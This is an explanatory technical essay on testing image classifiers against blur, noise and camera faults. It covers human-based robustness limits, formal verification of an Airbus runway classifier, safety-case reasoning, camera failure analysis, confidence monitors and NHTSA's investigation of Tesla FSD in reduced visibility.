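1. Measure how much each alteration changes the picture for a viewer. The visual change is $\Delta_v = 1-\mathrm{VIF}$, where VIF estimates how much of the visible information survives. It counts as zero if the change is invisible or improves the picture.
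2. Show people original and altered pictures. About 2,000 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it contained a car. For each of eight perturbations, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures.
3. Sort the altered pictures by $\Delta_v$ and find where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals.
4. Require the classifier to be at least as accurate on pictures altered up to that limit as on the originals.
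5. Alter test pictures at random strengths within the limit and check, with 95% confidence, that the classifier's accuracy hasn't fallen.

A second requirement is that the classifier's answer stays the same when the image is perturbed, which can be checked without correct labels. The same software setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. For example, brightening may reveal an object in a dark picture but hide one in a bright picture. It is therefore important to measure the visual change instead of the setting.

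| Perturbation | Limit on $\Delta_v$, ImageNet | Limit on $\Delta_v$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The limits are much lower for the small CIFAR-10 pictures, so an engineer can't reuse the limits for one kind of picture on another. They also depend on the classification task. People could still tell whether a picture contained a car after defocus had removed almost all the visible information, as measured by VIF. Telling an ambulance from a van would surely be harder, and a classifier for that task would need its own trials.

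None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, but the test is so strict that a network unaffected by noise would fail it 19 times out of 20. To pass, a network's upper limit on lost accuracy must be zero or less. ResNet-50 was 0.45 percentage points less accurate on noisy pictures than on the originals, with a standard error of 0.61, so its upper limit was $0.45+1.645\times0.61=1.45$ points. A rule that allowed a loss of up to 2 points would pass ResNet-50 and still fail several of the CIFAR-10 networks, one of which lost 8 points when contrast changed.

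The test was easier for the people, because a drop in their accuracy counted only if it was statistically significant. If a group of pictures has 250 answers and people normally get 95% right, a drop of less than 2 points would usually not be significant. With more participants, smaller drops would count, which would lower the limit. The first requirement also compares a classifier only with itself, so one that always answers "car" would pass unless the engineer sets a minimum accuracy on unaltered pictures.

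### How people compare with networks

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to sort photographs into ten dog breeds, with no time limit and example pictures available on screen. People got 92.9% of the clean pictures right and took a median of 6 seconds per picture. Three networks did about as well on clean pictures but much worse under heavy blur and noise, even after further training on the same distortion. People and networks also tended to make different mistakes.

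The procedure may have favoured the people over the networks. Each picture first appeared at the strongest of five distortion levels. If a person answered wrongly, the picture came back later at a weaker level. If they answered correctly, they also got credit for all the weaker levels. Someone guessing at random would be right at least once in five attempts for $1-0.9^5=41\%$ of pictures. When a picture came back, participants could also infer that their last answer to it had been wrong. The networks went through the same procedure, but those trained only on clean pictures tended to repeat one or two answers under heavy distortion, so they gained less from extra attempts.

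In a second study, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) showed each picture for only 100 milliseconds, too short for any eye movement. Eight people chose among eight easy categories, such as flamingo and elephant, and got 99.3% of the clean pictures right. They still did far better on distorted pictures than networks trained on clean ones. Networks with further training on the distortion came close to human accuracy except at the strongest distortion levels.

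*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest laboratory comparison of people and networks of the period, with 82,880 trials and 12 kinds of distortion. Most experiments had five or six participants. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and chose one of 16 categories. People and three ImageNet networks did about equally well when the colours changed. People did better under every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise and blur. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

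Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin. But a network trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored only 11% to 14% on the missing type. A network trained specifically on that noise scored over 70%, and guessing would score 6%. Laugros and colleagues found instead that robustness to one kind of noise carried over almost completely to others. The strength of the noise probably explains much of the difference, since Laugros and colleagues used distortions only up to the strength that begins to bother a person, while Geirhos and colleagues replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

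An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), reduces each accuracy curve to the perturbation strength at which accuracy reaches 50%. If accuracy is 62% at a noise level of 0.2 and 42% at 0.3, a straight line between them crosses 50% at 0.26. This makes it easy to compare people with a network, but most pass marks are far above 50%.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 21 newer models against 7,718 people online, with 14 corruptions and the same 16 categories and viewing time. They plotted accuracy against $\Delta_v$ from 0 to 1 and computed

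$$1-\frac{\text{area by which people lead the model}}{\text{area under the human curve}}$$

A model scores 1 only if it's at least as accurate as people at every strength. No model scored 1, and the gap was largest for blur. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.57 on frosted-glass blur, and brief further training on about 12,000 pictures raised this to 0.77. Vision transformers came closest to people. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models, including DINOv2, did better than people once $\Delta_v$ passed 0.85. Similarly, the best model on LAION-C beat people on some of the heavier distortions.

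The newest models in that comparison date from 2023, so the gap may have narrowed. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training imitates how human eyesight develops from infancy. Their accuracy roughly follows the human curve as blur increases, while an ordinary network's drops sharply.

### When nobody could recognise the object

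When noise completely hides the cat in a photograph, the label "cat" is still true, but the picture is no longer a fair test. Scoring a classifier on such pictures penalises it for failing to find information that isn't there and rewards lucky guesses.

Correct answers at extreme severity may not depend on the object at all. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures in seven steps until nobody could make out the outlines of objects. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, not far above guessing. But when the model gave the same answer at every step, that answer was right 93.3% of the time. The models presumably relied on coarse colours or on the usual answers to such questions, and neither is a good reason to trust them in a car.

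A system that can refuse to answer should do so once the picture is unreadable. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives two examples of how multimodal models responded to degraded images. Claude correctly identified the location of a photographed bridge as Kyoto, and its stated confidence fell from 90% to 70% over the first three levels of defocus. At the fourth level, it identified the location as Lake Como in Italy, with 75% confidence. GPT-4V answered correctly at first, gave confused answers as noise increased, and finally refused to answer. These are single conversations with models that are now old, so they don't show how common the problem is.

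A tester can split the accuracy curve at two levels of perturbation, both based on human performance. The classifier has to be right up to the human limit, the level at which people stop recognising objects reliably. It should report low confidence or decline to answer once people do no better than chance. Between those levels, some people recognise the object and others don't, and the tester can report the accuracy without setting a pass mark.

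Human performance is the wrong standard for some uses. A camera that inspects machine parts may need to find scratches that a person would miss, and Geirhos and colleagues' specialised networks show that software can beat people on a known distortion. A human limit would be too lenient there, but it could be too strict for a system that can discard a blurred frame and take another. The limit also depends on viewing time, which is an arbitrary choice. A 200-millisecond glance makes for a controlled experiment, but a radiologist may study a scan for minutes, so a limit based on glances would be too lenient for software that replaces that work. Human limits also don't account for how much harm an error causes.

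### Every picture between two tested strengths

A sweep tests only a few points in the chosen range. Shen and colleagues divided the scale of visual change into 40 equal parts and counted how many contain at least 20 ImageNet-C pictures. By this measure, Gaussian blur covers 56% of the scale, Gaussian noise 44% and motion blur 33%. The noise set has almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5, where most ordinary snapshots would fall.

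For some perturbations, the tester can check every setting in the range. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, do this by using the fact that pixels in an image file take only whole values from 0 to 255. A brightness shift can be any number, but shifts of 10.1 and 10.2 give the same picture after rounding. Their program, VeriVis, finds every setting at which the rounded picture changes and runs the classifier once for each distinct picture. The table gives the maximum number of pictures for a 224 by 224 pixel input and the average time per input for VGG-19 on a laptop.

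| Change | Range | Distinct pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging blur | windows 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 1.4 s |
| Brightness shift | −100 to 100 grey levels | 200 | 5 s |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 s |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 715 s |

Pei and colleagues counted a violation whenever altering a picture changed the network's top answer. Six ImageNet networks averaged between 22 and 43 violations over 200 brightness shifts, although the averages come from only ten pictures. In an example with MobileNet, a small network for phones, blur caused errors when the window was wider than about 6 pixels, so a few tests would have located the limit. The brightness errors followed no obvious pattern. A classifier can therefore be right at two neighbouring strengths in a sweep and wrong somewhere between them.

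VeriVis found no violations for an average of 31.7% of pictures. This average covers only MobileNet and four changes, one of which turns the picture upside down, so it isn't a general measure of robustness to camera faults. For median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, it found none for 28.5% of pictures, compared with a clean accuracy of 70.7%.

Listing every picture works only when a perturbation has few adjustable settings. Combining the blurs and brightness shifts above with 400 small sideways shifts gives $9\times200\times400=720{,}000$ pictures, which would take VGG-19 about 70 minutes for one input. The blur has few settings because its window size is a whole number of pixels. A defocus disc can have any radius, and different pixels change value at different radii, so there could be millions of distinct pictures. Listing is impossible for noise.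 If each of 150,528 colour values can stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, the number of possible pictures has more than 71,000 digits.

### Proving that the label cannot change

Formal verification handles such ranges by calculating what the classifier could do for any picture in them. Suppose a classifier has two pixels as input and computes

$$m=3x_1-2x_2-0.5$$

It answers "aircraft" if $m$ is positive and "vehicle" otherwise. A picture with $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$ gives $m=0.5$, so the answer is "aircraft".

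A brightness shift adds the same amount $b$ to both pixels, which gives $m=0.5+3b-2b=0.5+b$. For any shift between −0.4 and 0.4, $m$ stays between 0.1 and 0.9, which proves that none of these infinitely many shifts changes the label.

With noise, each pixel can move independently by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst case lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, so $m$ falls to $0.5-5\varepsilon$. The label is safe only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1, whereas the same picture tolerates any brightness shift of less than 0.5. The limit is lower for noise because the worst pattern makes every weight reduce $m$, while in a brightness shift the effects of the positive and negative weights partly cancel.

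The difference grows with the number of pixels, as it did between the attacks and random noise compared earlier. With 1,024 pixels, half weighted 0.1 and half −0.1, the worst noise pattern lowers $m$ by $102.4\varepsilon$, random noise within the same limits typically changes it by about $1.8\varepsilon$, and a brightness shift doesn't change it at all. In verification studies, robustness to "noise" means robustness to the worst possible pattern, which is an adversarial perturbation and not the grain of a real sensor.

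Many real networks consist of linear steps separated by ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. The verifier first calculates the range of values that each unit could receive. If those values are all positive or all negative, the unit behaves linearly. If both signs are possible, the verifier may have to examine two cases. Twenty such units can produce about a million combinations, so verifiers try to rule out most of them early. The verifier either proves that the label stays the same across the whole range, finds a counterexample (a picture within the range that gets a different label), or runs out of time.

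### The runway classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to an Airbus prototype that sorts greyscale pictures from taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The classifier takes 32 by 32 pixel pictures and has about 8,000 ReLU units. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3%). Airbus doesn't plan to use this version in its products.

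For each correctly classified picture, the researchers used a verifier called Marabou to check whether any picture within a given range would get a different label. The ranges covered brightness shifts, noise and combinations of the two. The table gives the share of pictures proved robust, out of the 1,097 for which the whole analysis finished in time. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a noise limit of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels.

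| Noise limit | No shift | Shift up to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 92.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.2% | 18.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

To test changes in contrast, Marabou multiplied each pixel's difference from a fixed grey value by a factor that could vary around 1. It proved the classifier robust on 96.3% of pictures when the factor could deviate from 1 by up to 0.1, 73.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9.

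Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, and discuss the noise as if it came from the camera. The two-pixel example shows why the worst noise pattern would do more harm in almost any classifier. Sweeping random noise on the same network could show much less sensitivity.

The noise figures also understate what the classifier can withstand. With a noise limit of 0.05 and no brightness shift, the detailed counts list 235 proofs and 325 counterexamples, leaving 537 of the 1,097 pictures undecided. The true share of robust pictures could therefore be anywhere from about 21% to 70%. The brightness results have no such gap, because Marabou reached an answer for every picture.

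Marabou had a time limit of 22,500 seconds, or just over six hours, per question and 80 hours per picture. Proofs for brightness alone took 70 to 84 seconds on average. For noise alone, the average rose from 315 seconds at a noise limit of 0.05 to 2,359 seconds at 0.15. A proof for a wide range also covers every narrower range within it, and a counterexample in a narrow range also counts for every wider range that contains it. Using these facts, the researchers settled 59% of the brightness and noise questions without running Marabou.

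VeriVis took only 5 seconds to check brightness changes alone on VGG-19, a far larger network. Its running time depends on how many pictures it tests and how fast the network runs, while the difficulty of a formal proof depends on the network's internal computations. Testing every possible picture is therefore better for a perturbation with one setting, and formal proof is more useful when many pixels can vary independently.

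The brightness formula in the runway study also doesn't clip pixel values. If a pixel at 0.8 brightens by 0.5, the proof covers a value of 1.3 instead of 1, the maximum an image file can store. The proofs for large increases in brightness therefore don't cover overexposed pictures with white areas.

### Blur and larger networks

The method that Elboher and colleagues used for contrast could also handle a simple kind of blur. They added an input layer with a single number, the contrast factor, from which the network computes every pixel. For blur, that number could be the share $t$ in a mixture of the sharp picture $x$ and a blurred copy $k*x$:

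$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,(k*x)$$

Every pixel then depends linearly on $t$, so an ordinary verifier can check all values from 0 to 1. But a half-and-half mixture looks like a sharp picture with a soft glow over it, not like a blur of half the width, so the proof would cover true defocus only at the two ends of the range. Larger networks remain difficult to verify because they have more ReLU units to split into cases, which Elboher and colleagues name as a major obstacle.

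Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by giving a statistical guarantee instead of a complete proof, and it works with a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the standard version in 2019. The system adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to many copies of a picture, classifies each one and reports the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

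$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of an exact vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The system estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level such as 99.9%. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. That is very little for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, where brightening every value by a single grey level is a change of length 1.52. The system can instead vary the brightness at random and take a vote. The same formula then covers any shift of up to 0.32, or about 82 grey levels, as long as no values clip. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, and each vote may take thousands of runs.

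### What the proofs leave open

These guarantees cover only particular pictures and altered versions of them. Pei and colleagues call this local safety, as opposed to global safety, which would cover every picture the system could ever receive. Nobody can list every scene at an airport, so performance on new pictures can only be estimated statistically. In the runway study, the classifier was correct on 958 of the 1,342 test pictures (71%) and was proved robust on them to brightness shifts of up to 0.5. This percentage is more useful to an engineer than the 87% figure, which excludes pictures that the classifier got wrong before any alteration and pictures whose checks timed out. The margin of error on the 71% is about 2.4 percentage points, provided new pictures resemble the test set. Neither the proofs nor the margin applies to pictures from an airport with unfamiliar vehicles.

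The guarantees also cover only the perturbation the formula describes. A proof for brightness shifts doesn't cover a shadow across half the picture, glare from a low sun or a dead column in the sensor, even when the change is too small for a person to notice.

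## What a sweep contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. Engineers write one for a particular system and use, such as driver-assistance software on motorways. A sweep result like "accuracy is 90% at this blur" can be part of the evidence. Concluding from it that the system is safe takes several more steps, and each needs a premise that the sweep can't establish by itself.

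| From | To | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on simulated blur | Accuracy on real blur | The simulation matches the camera |
| Accuracy on the test scenes | Accuracy on the scenes met in use | The test pictures represent the operating conditions |
| Accuracy at each strength | Error rate in use | The engineer knows how often each strength and combination occurs |
| Error rate per picture | Rate of dangerous behaviour | The engineer knows which errors matter and whether the rest of the system corrects them |
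| Rate of dangerous behaviour | Rate of harm | The engineer knows how often someone is in the way and can't avoid it |
| Rate of harm | "Acceptably safe" | The rate is below a limit that a responsible authority accepts |

Formal proofs and pass marks based on human eyesight can strengthen the accuracy claim, but they don't supply the premises further down the table.

Suppose a car uses the classifier to read stop signs. Blur of the tested strength affects 2% of approaches to a sign, and the classifier misreads 10% of the blurred signs. The car's map and later frames fail to correct 5% of those errors, and crossing traffic is close enough to hit in 1% of the uncorrected cases. Multiplying the four numbers gives one collision per million approaches. The sweep measured only the 10%. If each of the other three could be three times as high, the risk could be 27 times as high, and testing more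 blurred pictures wouldn't narrow that range. The 5% must also be measured on blurred approaches, because whatever blurred the first frame has probably blurred the later ones too.

### How often each condition occurs

The average error rate across test conditions estimates the error rate in use only if the tester weights each condition by how often it occurs in use. The table gives an invented example. Its last two columns add an assumption about how often an error leads to a crash.

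| Condition | Share of pictures | Error rate | Errors per million pictures | Crashes per error | Crashes per billion pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 1% | 9,800 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Moderately degraded | 1.9% | 10% | 1,900 | 1 in 100,000 | 19 |
| Severely degraded | 0.1% | 60% | 600 | 1 in 1,000 | 600 |

The weighted error rate is

$$0.98\times1\%+0.019\times10\%+0.001\times60\%=1.23\%$$

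while the plain average of the three error rates is 23.7%. The plain average would be right only if each condition occurred a third of the time. It also depends on how the tester divides up the conditions, since splitting "clear" into "sunny" and "cloudy", with 1% errors in each, would lower it to 18%.

The weighted error rate of 1.23% is correct but a poor guide to risk, because severely degraded pictures account for only 5% of the errors and about 95% of the crashes. An engineer trying to lower the error rate would work on clear pictures, since halving the errors there would reduce it to 0.74%. Removing every error on severely degraded pictures would reduce it only to 1.17%, but would prevent nearly all the crashes.

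Errors in rare conditions may well be more dangerous than errors in common ones. Dense fog or a low sun that blinds the camera can also blind the driver who is supposed to correct the classifier's mistakes. The frequency of rare conditions is also the hardest to estimate. If the severe condition actually occurs 0.3% of the time, with clear weather reduced to match, the weighted error rate rises only to 1.35%, but the number of crashes almost triples.

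A safety case therefore needs the error rate, frequency and likely consequences of each condition separately. A sweep supplies the first of these.

### What a run without failures shows

Testers often want to show that a serious failure is rare, and the best result they can hope for is that it never happens in the test. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

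$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

As with margins of error, altered copies of one photograph don't count as independent trials. Suppose a tester makes 75 altered copies of each of 100 photographs and sees no serious failure in the 7,500 pictures. Counting every copy as a trial gives a limit of 0.04%. But if all the copies of a photograph succeed or fail together, there are only 100 trials, and the limit is 3%. For cases in between, a common approximation is

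$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of copies per photograph and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $\rho=0.5$, the 7,500 pictures are worth about 197 independent ones, for a limit of roughly 1.5%. Seventy-five more photographs would usually be better evidence than 75 more versions of the same one.

The trials must also be new. If a team finds a failure, retrains the classifier and then sees no failures on the same pictures, the rule no longer applies, because the team has fitted the classifier to the test.

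### Choosing what to test

A sweep can only reveal failures in the conditions that somebody thought to include. Engineers have two established ways to draw up the list.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists how each component can fail, works out the cause and effect of each failure, and ranks the failures by probability and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci did this for the lens, body, colour filter, sensor and ISP of a vehicle camera. Their list includes some faults that ordinary corruption benchmarks leave out, such as condensation inside the lens, a failed vibration-reduction mechanism, and bright lines where a laser distance scanner (LIDAR) has damaged the sensor. It also separates failures that alter the picture from those that produce no picture, which are much easier for a system to detect.

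They left out the ranking because they had no reference data for credible risk ratings. This matters in a safety case because an engineer can learn from their list that ice on the lens belongs in the test, but not whether to expect it once a winter or once in the life of the car.

CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues introduced in 2015, adapts the hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, to computer vision. The analyst lists the properties of the whole scene, including the light, the air, the objects and the camera, then combines each with guide words such as "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". Applied to light, "more" suggests glare and "less" suggests a dark, noisy picture. Applied to an object, "as well as" suggests its reflection in a shop window. An FMEA of the camera would not identify this reflection, because nothing in the camera has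 failed.

Both methods depend on what the participants can imagine, though the guide words make them less likely to miss something obvious. Neither method determines which corruption strengths to test. Those have to come from measurements, such as how far the lens drifts out of focus across the car's operating temperatures.

### From failed images to missed cars

Ceccarelli and Secci turned their analysis into 130 test configurations and ran six object detectors on street pictures from KITTI, a public collection recorded from a car in Karlsruhe. Four of the detectors use one camera. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, estimate distance by comparing pictures from two cameras, and only one of the two failed in the test. The score was average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the cars and reports fewer false ones. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the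 correct box by at least 70%.

The table gives AP for the single-camera detector built on ResNet-50 and for Disp R-CNN. For dirt, scratches and rain, it gives the worst result among several overlaid pictures.

| Failure | ResNet-50 | Disp R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% |
| Dirt on the lens | 78% | 89% |
| Broken or scratched lens | 60% | 81% |
| Rain on the lens | 21% | 71% |
| Strong colour fringes | 34% | 68% |
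| Strong colour fringes with blur | 7% | 38% |

Dead pixels barely affected the detectors. Ceccarelli and Secci tried 1, 50, 200 and 500 black pixels, one black vertical line, and a set of three lines. The largest drop was from 88% to 84%, for the ResNet-50 detector with 500 dead pixels. Dark bands across the picture had an equally small effect. With a black line down the middle, Disp R-CNN's score for locating cars in three dimensions rose from 58% to 63%. Ceccarelli and Secci dismiss the other small gains under damage as fluctuations but call this one a partial exception.

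No detector scored above 60% when the software averaged each pixel over a 10 by 10 square, although a person could still make out the vehicles. Removing the colours brought most of the detectors below 10%. A likely reason is that none of the six had trained on pictures with altered colours. Some results reflect software more than vision. For example, the simulated demosaicing failure doubled the size of the picture, and several detectors then scored zero or stopped running.

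A detector can draw a box correctly on the picture and still misjudge where the object is in three-dimensional space. With strong colour fringes, Disp R-CNN's average precision fell from 90% to 68% for boxes drawn on the picture, but from 58% to 9% for boxes placed in three-dimensional space. The detector still found most of the cars but was usually wrong about where they were. A sweep that scored only the labels or the flat boxes would miss this error, which matters for a braking system because it depends on the distance to the car.

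The choice of configurations can also distort an average. Of the test's 130 configurations, 36 were dirt, 25 were blur and six were dead pixels or lines. A plain average would give dirt six times the influence of dead pixels and lines, because the researchers had 36 pictures of dirt to overlay.

### From failed images to collisions

Ceccarelli and Secci next tested 17 of the failure configurations in Carla, a driving simulator. At each step, the driving program received one 384-by-160-pixel picture and the car's speed. It marked five points on the road ahead, and a simple controller steered, accelerated or braked to follow them. The car drove 150 times with a clean camera and 150 times with each configuration, for a total of 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. The runs covered straight roads, single turns and longer routes in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians.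 A run failed if the car hit something or took too long.

With clean pictures, the car had four collisions, all on the longer routes. It had five with a single black pixel and six with dark bands. It did worst with black pictures, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The driving program had trained on blurred and noisy pictures, but that training evidently did not prepare it for blur and noise this strong.

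Image quality did not reliably predict whether the car would crash. Some runs succeeded with a completely black picture because the car drove blindly down a straight road and met no obstacle. In other runs, the program could still detect the vehicle ahead well enough to stop for it, but the picture was too poor for it to plan a turn, and most collisions happened in turns. Sometimes the car stopped to avoid a vehicle and never set off again, which counts as a failed run but is much less dangerous than a collision.

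The same damage can therefore be harmless on one road and dangerous on another, and a sweep of separate pictures can't show which. The simulation had five collisions in 150 runs with one black pixel, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 8% for the collision rate, so these runs alone can't show that the pixel is harmless. The pixel was also always in the bottom right corner. On the straight roads and single turns, the clean camera had no collisions in 100 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for its collision rate. That limit is optimistic because all the runs were in one town, with the other vehicles and pedestrians starting from the same positions.

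Ceccarelli and Secci describe the driving program as robust to 200 dead pixels, but also cite the collisions it had at that number as a reason to take small failures seriously. Two hundred pixels are 0.3% of that small picture, a far higher share than wear would produce. The detector and driving results suggest that scattered dead pixels are a minor risk compared with rain, blur or ice, although a dead pixel in an unlucky position could still matter in a particular system.

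### Noticing bad pictures and refusing to classify

A system doesn't have to classify every picture correctly if it notices the ones it can't handle. KS(conf), which Sun and Lampert proposed in 2018, looks for a change in the classifier's confidence. It collects the confidence of the last $m$ answers and compares their distribution with the distribution on ordinary validation pictures. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

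$$D=\max_t\big|F_{\text{recent}}(t)-F_{\text{ordinary}}(t)\big|$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of answers with confidence of at most $t$. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit on $D$ is about $1.63/\sqrt m$, or 0.163 for 100 pictures. Suppose 30% of ordinary answers have a confidence below 0.8. If 50% of the last 100 do, the gap is at least 0.2 and the program raises an alarm. It needs no correct labels and no list of possible faults.

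The method works on batches, so it can't reject a single bad picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second fills a batch of 100 every 3.3 seconds, so a 1% false alarm rate per batch means a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. There could be more in practice, because the test assumes independent pictures and neighbouring video frames are alike. The method may also miss cases in which confidence hardly changes, as with Ferdous's small model, which was guessing on dark pictures.

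Some newer methods assess each picture separately. Paul and colleagues' small network predicts how much a distortion will harm the classifier, and Nam and colleagues count how often the classifier's answer stays the same when its internal signals are changed slightly. Other checks need no machine learning. An entirely black or white picture is easy to detect, and embedded circuits can find dead pixels. Ceccarelli and Secci found known mitigations for nearly every failure on their list but no system that handles all of them. The hardest pictures for any monitor to catch are probably those that still look acceptable but already cause the classifier to make mistakes.

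A sweep is a good way to test the monitor as well as the classifier. Suppose that, at a certain blur, the classifier gets 60 of 100 pictures right, and the monitor rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The system then answers 56 pictures, 48 of them correctly, and refuses the other 44. This reduces the error rate among answered pictures from 40% to 14%. A test report needs both the error rate and the number of refusals, since a system that refuses every picture would make no errors.

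Whether refusing to classify an image makes the system safer depends on what happens next. In a factory, a worker can inspect the part by hand, which only takes extra time. A moving car has to slow down, use another sensor or hand control to the driver, who needs time to react. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a warning two seconds before a collision leaves 60 metres, and the car may cover most of that before an attentive driver's braking takes effect.

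### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a monitor of this kind. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects this software fails in glare, fog and airborne dust.

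NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which also covers six more recent incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

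Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also said publicly that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of vision from glare.

We can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles without knowing how far the cars drove with FSD in fog or glare, and the true number of crashes. NHTSA believes the count may be missing some crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. The crashes do show that the failure happens on real roads, which a sweep of altered pictures could not establish.

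In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), whose questions resemble the specification for a sweep. NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, it asks for a physical measure such as the visibility range. It also asks how much time passes between the first sign of an obstruction, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the handover to the driver. Its definition of reduced visibility excludes what the car can clear by itself, for instance with wipers, headlights or a change of exposure. A sweep that alters finished pictures can't make that distinction, because the camera can't respond to changes made after the picture is taken.

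Distances are useful because they connect image quality to a safe speed. Suppose a detector needs at least 5% of an object's contrast. In the standard fog model, contrast at distance $d$ falls to $e^{-\kappa d}$, so the detection range is about $3/\kappa$. That is 150 metres in fog with $\kappa=0.02$ per metre and 50 metres with $\kappa=0.06$. A car at 30 metres per second, with 1.5 seconds of reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. In the thinner fog, it can stop for a stationary car that it has just detected. In the thicker fog, it would have to slow down to about 17 metres per second, or 62 kilometres per hour. A sweep with a validated fog model could estimate the detection range, and the safe speed can then be calculated from that range, the reaction time and the braking rate.

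In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the questions from 12 August to 23 September. The question about detection distances kept its original date. By early December 2026, Tesla had not issued a recall and NHTSA had not closed the case. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would decide whether to force one.

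### What standards and law require

Car safety standards separate two kinds of hazard that a sweep tends to mix. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a dead sensor column. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the design isn't good enough, as when low sun blinds a working camera.

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, by how often the situation arises (exposure), and by whether people can still prevent harm (controllability). It then assigns a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. For a hazard that could kill and that the driver can't control, the level is D if the situation takes up more than 10% of operating time, C for 1% to 10%, and B for less than 1%. The three conditions in the weighting example would therefore get D, C and B. The rare condition counts for less than the common one, but for far more than it does in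 a weighted error rate.

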